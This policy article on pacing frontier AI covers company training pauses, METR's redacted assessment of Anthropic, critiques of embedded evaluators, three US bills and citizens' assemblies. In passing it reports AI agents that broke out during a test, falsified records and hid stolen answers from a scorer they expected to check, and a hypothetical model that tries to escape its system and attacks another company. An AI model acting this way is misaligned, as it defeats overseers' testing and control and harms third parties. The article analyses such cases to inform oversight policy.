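OpenAI paused some of its work twice. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026) that on August 18, almost a month before Amodei's first essay, the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a broader second pause, from September 20 to October 1, when the company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and reviews each model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release.

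OpenAI paused its most advanced work in September to fix a fault, whereas Amodei wants companies to slow down even when nothing has gone wrong. Still, the pause lasted more than a week and no law required it, so a leading company can evidently slow down, at least for short periods.

Anthropic's delay is closer to what Amodei has in mind. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

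According to Parekh, Anthropic has also stopped general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. These measures involve sacrifices, but Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments, and the company can end them at any time.

### The first evaluators at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and holding early talks with others, including Hugging Face. The White House accord Anthropic signed in September also includes a pledge to use outside auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic could still require redactions of some sensitive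 findings.

Three weeks later, METR published an assessment of whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which is Amodei's first reason for pacing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use from August 12 to October 29. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks that people can specify clearly and grade. They would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

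Part of the estimate rests on an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, but other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. These findings give Amodei's first reason some support, but they also create a problem for his fifth principle and for the growth bounds in a federal bill called the SAFE AI Act. A legal limit on capability growth needs a number that companies can't easily dispute, and evaluators with unusual access could not determine whether the pace of progress on the index had barely increased or nearly tripled.

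Readers cannot check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

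Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that he accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them because the material had commercial value and might help competitors speed up. The concern about competitors is a good one, because publishing methods for faster progress would defeat the purpose of pacing. It also means that a company has the most to hide when its research is accelerating. A regulator with a legal right to the evidence could examine it without publishing it.

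METR read the private version of Anthropic's August report and found it less reassuring than the public one. Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it thought it plausible that the overall factor did exceed 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

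### Karpf's criticism

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, published *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) five days after Amodei's first essay. He believes that Amodei is sincere and agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he argues that Amodei puts his business ahead of his worries. Anthropic was winning the AI race, had just recorded two profitable quarters, and was preparing to sell shares to the public on talk of a $30 trillion market. Karpf wrote that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public." The company went public in November, less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay.

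Karpf also argues that every part of the plan suits Anthropic. The government would make all companies adopt the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so most of the burden of changing would fall on its rivals, and Anthropic could revise its proposals as soon as they became inconvenient. He thinks it is a mistake to let an industry shape its own regulation, even when its leaders mean well. He would rather the government enforce existing law, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

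Karpf is hardest on the embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators invited by the company have no comparable power. Karpf also asks who would pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the employees they sit beside, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company eventually. If they earn as much, the money will come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

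Karpf is wrong on an important point when he says Amodei believes "we ought to trust the AI industry to effectively regulate itself". Amodei had asked for government power over releases before Karpf wrote. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), a summary of Amodei's June essay, describes mandatory outside testing and government power to block unsafe models. In November he answered the charge, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company's defection could endanger the public.

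The point about self-interest is stronger. A limit on progress would tend to keep companies in their current order, with Anthropic near the top, and Anthropic also makes political donations. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November essay, which is weak evidence that investors did not expect pacing to ruin the company. However, the leading company would normally be the first to reach a capability threshold and have a training run blocked. A rule can benefit Anthropic and still be good for everyone else, which is a reason to have someone other than Anthropic write the details.

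METR's experience supports much of what Karpf says about evaluators. One member of its team at Anthropic discussed a job with the company during this period, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, one of the first things an inspector of pacing would want to know. METR also noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. It had admitted in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered an earlier exercise with several developers, that its need for good relations with companies affected which redactions it contested.

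Karpf drew on Gyges (2026), who argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges doesn't consider an evaluator independent if it accepts free use of the companies' models. Gyges also traces a $10 million grant to METR through a program at the research organization RAND to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization whose main funders have invested in Anthropic and whose former head now works there. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that apply to accountants. These ties are a good reason to want other evaluators as well, but they don't show that METR has softened a finding.

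METR's published work suggests that it will criticize its host. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" and faulted the company's reliance on a small staff survey. Anthropic let METR back in afterwards. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. This addresses one conflict of interest, but the prospect of a better-paid job could still influence them.

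Amodei's third principle would make inviting embedded evaluators a legal duty, which answers Karpf's main objection to them. Their independence would still depend on who chooses and pays them and who makes the final decision on redactions. At Anthropic, the company currently makes that decision.

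## Federal bills that would let the government block a model

Three proposals in Congress would let the government stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has revised her FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. The same week, Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, put out a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

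*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ on who examines the model and what happens if the government doesn't act.

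### What each bill would require

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the sponsors turned the part on frontier AI into a bill in only seven weeks. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with two cosponsors from each party.

The July version relied on frameworks, which are companies' written plans for reducing catastrophic risk. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, two kinds of outsiders would check them. Government-licensed private bodies called independent verification organizations would judge whether a very large developer's framework would be adequate if followed. An auditor would then certify whether each large developer was following its framework. The Commerce Department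 would step in only when a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules, license the verifiers and receive incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The official would have 180 days to set rules for verifiers and minimum requirements for frameworks. Whether the bill covers a company would depend partly on how much it spends on AI research and development. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte welcomed this because it would spare smaller companies.

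Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the July bill let developers decide whether to release a dangerous model. The revised bill would let the government block a model, but Hashim and colleagues still consider it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

Schiff's bill would create a licensing system that requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It too would rely on independent verification organizations. His news release, carried by Targeted News Service, says the bill targets "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development".

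The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs also promised civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers. These fines would be much milder than the prison terms in Sanders and Casar's bill.

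| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Large developers, with more duties for very large ones (July version) | Developers of the most advanced models | Developers of frontier models |
| Who examines the model or company | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| What a company must satisfy | Its own framework, which outsiders check | A licensing authority | Safety standards set by the government |
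| Main point of control | The government blocks a dangerous model | The company needs approval before release | Tests come before internal use and before release |

SAFE would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, with Hugging Face the obvious example. Hashim and colleagues call this liability regime ambitious. In an ordinary negligence case, a victim usually has to prove that the company was careless, which is difficult when the evidence is millions of lines of a model's reasoning on the company's own computers.

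### One model under the three bills

In this hypothetical example, each bill is fully in force. A large company trains a model from January to April. In May its researchers begin using the model to help build the next one, and the company plans to sell it from September. The model is very good at breaking into computers. It also sometimes tries to leave the system it is running in when it gets stuck on a task, a flaw nobody has noticed.

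In January, SAFE is the bill most likely to affect the training run, because it would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve. If the planned model would exceed the limit, the company would have to make it smaller or wait. Under FRONTIER, the company could train the model if it had an adequate framework that allowed it. MONITOR would require a licence for release, so the company wouldn't need one yet.

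In May, SAFE's government evaluators test the model before the researchers start using it. If they find the flaw and the model fails the safety standard, the company cannot use it internally. Under FRONTIER, whether the company can use the model depends on its own framework. An auditor could catch the company breaking a rule against using such a model, but only if the company had written one. MONITOR's licensing requirement would not by itself prevent the four months of internal use.

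MONITOR has its strongest effect in September, when the company has to wait for approval and the regulator can refuse if the verifiers have found the flaw. Under SAFE, the model undergoes another test. Under FRONTIER, the company can go ahead unless the government blocks it.

If everyone missed the flaw and the model attacked another company in October, SAFE would let the commerce secretary order a halt, and the victim could sue. FRONTIER would require the developer to report the attack if it met the bill's definition of a critical safety incident. The July definition included loss of control, which would probably cover the attack. It also included a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, but only "outside a designed evaluation". That exception makes sense for tests meant to provoke deception, but a company's lawyers could argue that it also covered OpenAI's agents, which falsified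 records during a hacking test.

None of the bills' pre-deployment checks would clearly have prevented the July break-in, because it happened during a test. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and a cosponsor of the July bill, wanted to add rules on keeping models contained. Such rules would have to apply before anyone knew how dangerous a model was, since the test is meant to find that out.

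Even SAFE's attention to internal use is fairly new in Congress. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a federal testing program. The stated purpose of their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is to give Congress evidence for later oversight. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, called the bill a great first step. But MIRI complained in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that companies would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally.

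### Licensing or outside verification

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing powerful models. Federal policymakers later turned against regulation, and the remaining agreement was about companies publishing safety frameworks. FRONTIER builds on that agreement, while MONITOR returns to the older, stricter idea of licensing.

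The difference between a licence and a power to block matters most when the regulator is slow or unsure. A company that needs a licence can't release its model until the regulator approves it, while under a power to block it can release the model until the regulator objects. An understaffed licensing office would therefore hold up harmless models, or clear the queue by approving models it had barely examined. If the same office had a power to block instead, it would let dangerous models through without noticing them.

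Any such system needs people who can do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined an earlier blueprint with a similar power to block models and concluded that this power would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The center, now called CAISSI, is small and has no permanent head. The institute also questioned the blueprint's plan to build a private testing industry from scratch. It thought government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies to examine.

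Supporters of private verifiers think the government would never keep up. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification. He argued in a Trahan release carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He wants verifiers to compete and to be accountable for real-world results. Private firms can also pay specialists more than a federal agency can, and they would keep working if an administration fired the agency's director.

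Competition could also make verifiers lenient. If a developer can choose its verifier, a strict one will lose customers. Credit-rating agencies had a similar reason to please the banks whose securities they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but detecting leniency takes some of the same expertise that the private market was supposed to supply. The government would also have to wait for that market to develop, which Americans for Responsible Innovation expects to take years.

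Because there are so few companies to examine, SAFE's government evaluators look like the better choice, provided that Congress pays for them. They would not depend on the company they examine for future work, and that dependence was the main weakness in METR's position at Anthropic. But they would work for an administration that might want to favor one company or punish another. Licensing is the easiest power to abuse in this way, because an official can hurt a company simply by not answering its application. Deadlines, written reasons and a right to go to court would help. Jacobs promises due process in the outline, though a company in a close race could lose months even if it won its case.

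The companies' own proposals need the same scrutiny. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and said it arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Amodei's five principles, published six weeks after the draft, are much stronger, and lawmakers can reasonably ask which of the two positions Anthropic's lobbyists will support.

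### SAFE's limits on growth

Unlike the other two bills, SAFE would, according to Hashim and colleagues, let CAISSI require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into developing frontier models. CAISSI could also make them "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Together these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A growth bound would limit how much models could improve in a given time, whereas Amodei's proposed waiting period would limit how soon a company could use a new model.

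Inputs such as computing power are easier to measure. If CAISSI let a company double the computing power it uses for training each year, an inspector could check compliance from records of chips and electricity. But companies also find ways to get more from the same computing power. If better methods tripled the value of each operation in a year, a company could increase its effective computing power sixfold and still obey the limit. CAISSI could tighten the limit to allow for this, but it would need a good estimate of how fast the methods were improving. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment included that information.

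A limit on capabilities would apply directly to what worries people, but it would be harder to enforce. If the law had capped Anthropic's progress at 1.5 times the earlier pace, the company could have cited the analysis of METR's data that gave 1.1, and CAISSI could have cited the one that gave 2.9. The bill would need to specify the method of measurement in advance, but companies would then have a reason to hold down their scores on the chosen tests, for example by not training for the skills tested.

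A company also can't know exactly how capable a model will be before training it. It could aim for a permitted gain in capability and overshoot, and the government would have to decide whether the company must keep the model out of use. A limit on training inputs, such as computing power, avoids that problem. The most workable version would probably limit training by computing power and use capability tests to decide what a company may do with the resulting model.

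Some lawmakers want to start by collecting better measurements. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which the Office of Rep. Whitesides presented as a response to the AI staff's July letter, would direct CAISSI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors on their own. The bill would not slow developers down, but CAISSI would struggle to set a sensible growth bound without this data.

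### Why 18 months matters

SAFE would give the commerce secretary emergency halting powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would begin 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues call this the draft's biggest problem.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at twice the earlier pace. If that continues, 18 months will bring about three years' progress at the earlier pace, with a plausible range of about two to four and a half years. A standard written for the models of the day might be badly out of date before it applied to anyone.

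Congress would also have to pass the bill. If the president signed it in July 2027, most duties would start in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. So the officials who wrote the standards might never enforce them, and their successors might not want to.

Some delay is reasonable because the government would have to write standards, take comments on them and hire evaluators companies can trust with their secrets. A rushed rule is also easier to overturn in court. The July version of FRONTIER allowed only 180 days for its main rules, but setting a deadline does not ensure that the government will have staff who can apply the rules or that the industry will be able to follow them.

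The emergency power would cover only part of the gap, because the secretary has to know about a danger before ordering a halt. If the embedded evaluators and incident reports come 18 months later, the secretary will depend until then on what companies volunteer, employees leak and victims notice. Congress could reduce this problem by starting evaluations and incident reporting earlier, since neither requires a finished safety standard.

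### What testing before release can reveal

All three bills depend on someone being able to recognize a dangerous model before the public gets it. This is possible for some dangers. If testers ask a model to break into a well-defended system and it succeeds, the government has a strong reason to act.

A passing result is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to do the dangerous thing or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. Users will have far more time than the testers did, and they may give the model better tools.

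Tests can also miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. A thousand independent trials would miss it about 90% of the time, and testers would need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If customers gave the model a million tasks a day, it would fail about 100 times daily. Testers can improve their odds by concentrating on situations likely to cause trouble, but they have to guess what those situations are.

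METR's investigation of the July break-in gives evidence from 2026 of three further limits. OpenAI's agents held back their stolen answers because they expected the scorer to check, so an agent that behaves well during an official examination may behave differently when it thinks nobody is checking.

The danger also came from many agents working together, which a test of one agent could not have revealed. Finally, a government evaluator would have as much text to analyze as METR did and, like METR, might have to rely on a model under investigation to do it.

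This evidence comes from one company's test, so a regulator can't use it to estimate how often tests miss a dangerous model. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety.

FRONTIER's supporters respond that verifiers would judge a company's whole approach to risk, including what it does when a test turns out to be wrong, so less would depend on any single result. Nicholas Garcia of the consumer group Public Knowledge, quoted in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, wants binding rules while companies develop models, before they deploy them and after the models "are in widespread use". Jacobs argues that SAFE "is built to adapt as the technology changes". SAFE's evaluators would also work inside the company, where they could learn things that a tester given a few weeks with a finished model would miss.

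Maloy makes the more modest claim that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. On that view, an imperfect test can still be worth requiring, just as a driving test is useful even though it misses some future bad drivers. But a single AI model could cause a catastrophe, which a single bad driver could not. A law built on imperfect tests therefore also needs incident reports, halting orders and liability to deal with models that have passed.

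Liability has the advantage of not depending on test results. The Institute for Security and Technology thought liability would give a company's other duties consequences, but noted that the blueprint it reviewed included liability only as a principle and that a workable standard still had to be written. Liability is also limited by what a company can pay, since a disaster may cost more than the company is worth.

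Shutdown powers are simpler, and they have support beyond these three bills. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described a July bill from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Such an order would work for a model running on the company's own computers, but it would do little about a model whose weights anyone can download or one that had copied itself elsewhere.

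### The Senate draft and its duty of care

Senators had been negotiating a different deal. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that members of both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Four days later, Stan (2026) relayed a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

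A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Doctors and carmakers already have one. Congress would not need to list every precaution, since the test in each case would be what a careful company would have done. The standard could rise as safety methods improved, without a new law.

Under a duty of care, courts usually decide whether a company was careful enough after someone has been hurt, and the first rulings could take years. The standard is also hard to define in a field with about five leading companies, because if all five skip an expensive precaution, each can cite the others in its defense. The power to block a model would have let the government act before the harm.

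The bill did not appear within the week. By October 9, a reported bill by John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was apparently a long way from a deal, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). This seems to have been the same effort. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would use the weeks after the November election to push through a bill of their choosing.

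### Prospects in the next Congress

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills in Congress that would regulate the AI industry or help it grow. As of mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The July version of FRONTIER is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925*. Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends in early January will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

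Democrats will then control both chambers, which helps all three proposals. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, will probably become its chair. In October she set out six principles for governing AI, which cover both catastrophic risks and other harms, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). She may therefore want a broader law than these bills, which focus on frontier AI.

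Republican votes will still matter, because a bill would probably need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Maloy's support makes SAFE the only one of the three bills with formal backing from both parties. The July version of FRONTIER had three Republican sponsors, including Obernolte, but he has not formally joined the revised bill. Trahan says she and Obernolte are still talking.

Nuala O'Connor, the technology governance expert who doubted that a legal mechanism existed for a federal pause, told Newsweek that safety requirements seemed to have bipartisan support. She thought these might include independent testing and reports on companies' safety frameworks and incidents. Such requirements are closer to FRONTIER than to a licence or a growth bound. A shutdown power may also attract enough votes, since Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce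 Committee, said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Such a compromise would let the government stop a model in an emergency but leave the initial release decision to the company.

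## Citizens' assemblies and the case for deliberation before deployment

The bills in Congress would leave officials, licensed testers and courts to decide which models are too dangerous to release. Some political theorists want ordinary people to help set limits before the models are released. They favor citizens' assemblies, in which people chosen by lot to match the population hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Governments have used the method for years. DemocracyNext's *AI Governance* cites a count of almost 600 assemblies by November 2021, on subjects from drug policy to abortion.

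### Why ask the public, and why before release

Sam Altman said this autumn that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, answers that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, and that a few executives and officials are making such decisions in private meetings. Supporters of a ban make the same argument from consent, which echoes John Locke's claim in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that nobody can come under another's political power without agreeing to it. AI companies do not govern anyone in Locke's sense, but people cannot easily avoid the risks the companies create, and *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) says they have "no exit and no voice".

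Locke also thought that once people form a political community, the majority decides for all of them. Consent is therefore a better argument for a vote than for an assembly, because a hundred people drawn by lot cannot consent on behalf of more than 300 million others who never chose them.

The argument from knowledge suits an assembly better. Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that a house's occupant judges it better than its builder. John Dewey made the same point in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), writing that the wearer knows best where a shoe pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Similarly, a researcher can measure how well a model breaks into a hospital's computers, but a nurse knows which of those computers the ward can do without for a day.

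Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, goes further in *Democratic Reason* (2013), arguing that a diverse group can outperform a group of experts because experts with similar training tend to overlook the same things. That works only if the members make different mistakes, and they may not if everyone has read the same briefing. Ordinary experience is also a much better guide to how AI is affecting people's jobs and children than to whether an unreleased model will escape its developer's control, because nobody has lived through such an escape.

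A different argument is that limits last longer when people accept how they were made. The philosopher Bernard Manin argued in 1987 that a decision is legitimate because everyone could take part in deliberating on it, not because it matches a will people already had. American AI policy could benefit from more durable limits, since Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within days of taking office. The usual success story is Ireland, where a citizens' assembly recommended legalizing abortion and about two-thirds of voters agreed in 2018. But because Ireland used both an assembly and a referendum, it is hard to say how much of the result's authority came from each.

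The remaining argument is about timing. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. People in 1900 could hardly have foreseen what cars would do to cities, and by the time the effects were obvious, suburbs had been built that depended on cars.

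Once a company publishes an AI model's weights, nobody can recall them. If the model runs only on the company's own computers, the company can still withdraw it, although customers who have built products on it will complain. So the case for deliberating before release is very strong for open models and weaker for a service the company can switch off.

Collingridge's dilemma is also a problem for supporters of assemblies, because people who meet before a release know as little about its effects as everyone else does. Collingridge had little faith in better forecasts, and wanted decision-makers to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could detect and correct cheaply. That supports releasing a model in stages, with someone able to stop the release at each stage, more than a single verdict in advance. An assembly could still be useful if it decided beforehand what evidence should stop the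 next stage.

### Landemore and Tang's assembly

On September 23, 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed a citizens' assembly to set the pace of frontier AI. Their proposal, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), came eleven days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. They start from the belief that companies and governments would all gain from slowing down together, but that each fears its rivals will race ahead. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt.

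They think the way out is "not coercion but an assurance mechanism". Each side has to be able to see that the others are holding back, which requires verification and a witness all sides believe. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do the verification. But the companies engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, so rival companies have little reason to trust the evaluators' findings, and rival governments have even less.

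The assembly would serve as the witness, independent of both the companies and national governments, and its members would together represent "humanity's diversity". It could not force anyone to slow down, so its influence would depend on the companies and governments believing it.

A citizens' assembly resembles a jury, whose verdict people accept partly because neither side hired the jurors. But jurors also hear the evidence, and an assembly might not. In the published version of METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. An assembly that saw only that version could not credibly reassure anyone. It would add more if it could choose the evaluators, or at least tell them what to look for.

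The organizers of a world assembly also have to decide how to divide the seats. Dividing them by population would give a body of 100 about 18 members from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. That is fair to humanity, but it would be very hard to persuade Congress to accept it. A lottery alone would not make the Chinese members independent, because they would go home to a government that punishes dissent.

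Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had set out a more detailed plan in August. She would prefer to begin with in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible, but she doubts there is time, so her plan has three tiers:

1. Within months, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do. Models would turn the answers into an interim draft, with regional differences marked.
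2. People would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. Landemore thinks the United Nations should convene it.

She compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite even though no court can enforce it. She adds that a country or company that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or chip supplies. Those would be serious penalties, but governments and chipmakers would have to impose them, since a citizens' assembly does not control the supply of chips.

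The August plan is less independent of the companies than the September plan because it relies on their models to pose the questions and summarize the answers. Landemore concedes that those models are not neutral. She cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that 25 leading models often expressed more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries it compared them with. Weinberg (2026) warns in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern this kind of AI-aided deliberation.

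Landemore defends an imperfect first draft by pointing out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations built on those constitutions and corrected the exclusion. But women in many countries waited more than a century for that correction. Landemore thinks superintelligence may arrive much sooner, so the people left out of the first tier might never get to take part.

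### How selection by lot works

Organizers usually begin by sending invitations to random addresses or phone numbers. In 2024, Taiwan's government wanted advice on fraudulent online advertisements made with AI. According to Tang, it texted 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people, who deliberated in groups of ten. Members had to persuade the other nine people in their group before an idea could advance.

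*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) describes an ideal lottery in which everyone in a population of *n* people has the same chance, *k*/*n*, of getting one of the panel's *k* seats. In practice, most people ignore the invitation, and those who accept are not typical of the population. Organizers therefore set quotas so that the panel has the right number of women, young people, graduates and so on.

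To see what quotas do, suppose 40% of adults have a university degree and the organizers post 20,000 letters to fill a panel of 100. Graduates are more likely to reply.

| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Letters received | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| People who volunteer | 560 (7%) | 240 (2%) |
| Seats under the quota | 40 | 60 |
| A volunteer's chance of a seat | 1 in 14 | 1 in 4 |
| Chance for anyone who got a letter | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

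A plain lottery among the 800 volunteers would give them all an equal chance of selection, but about 70 of the 100 members would be graduates. The quota gives volunteers very unequal chances but restores equal chances among the people who received letters, which is closer to the ideal.

Real panels have quotas for several characteristics at once, which can still leave some combinations unrepresented. If a panel needs 50 women and 20 people under 30, all 20 young people could be men. Organizers could set a quota for every combination, but six characteristics with four categories each make 4,096 combinations, far more than there are seats. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) describes a common compromise, in which organizers set joint quotas for, say, gender and race and a separate one for income.

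Organizers then have to find 100 volunteers who together meet every quota. Older software filled the seats step by step, and *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* points out that it guaranteed no volunteer a minimum chance of selection, so someone with an unlucky combination of characteristics might have had almost none. Software using a method published in *Nature* in 2021 finds many panels that meet all the quotas, gives each panel a probability so that the volunteers' chances are as equal as the quotas allow, and then draws one panel at random using those probabilities.

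Equal chances also reduce the reward for lying. In the example, a graduate who hid her degree would raise her chance of selection from 1 in 14 to 1 in 4. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) therefore evaluates lotteries on their resistance to such manipulation as well as their fairness and transparency.

The selection can still arouse suspicion, because many different lotteries can give each volunteer the same chance, and the software has to choose one. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes algorithms that remove this choice by spreading the probability across the eligible panels as evenly as the rules permit (maximizing entropy). Only one lottery does this, so the organizers control only the quotas, which they have to justify anyway. Limiting their control matters more for an assembly on frontier AI than for one on a town's bus routes, because rival companies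 and governments would look for signs of rigging.

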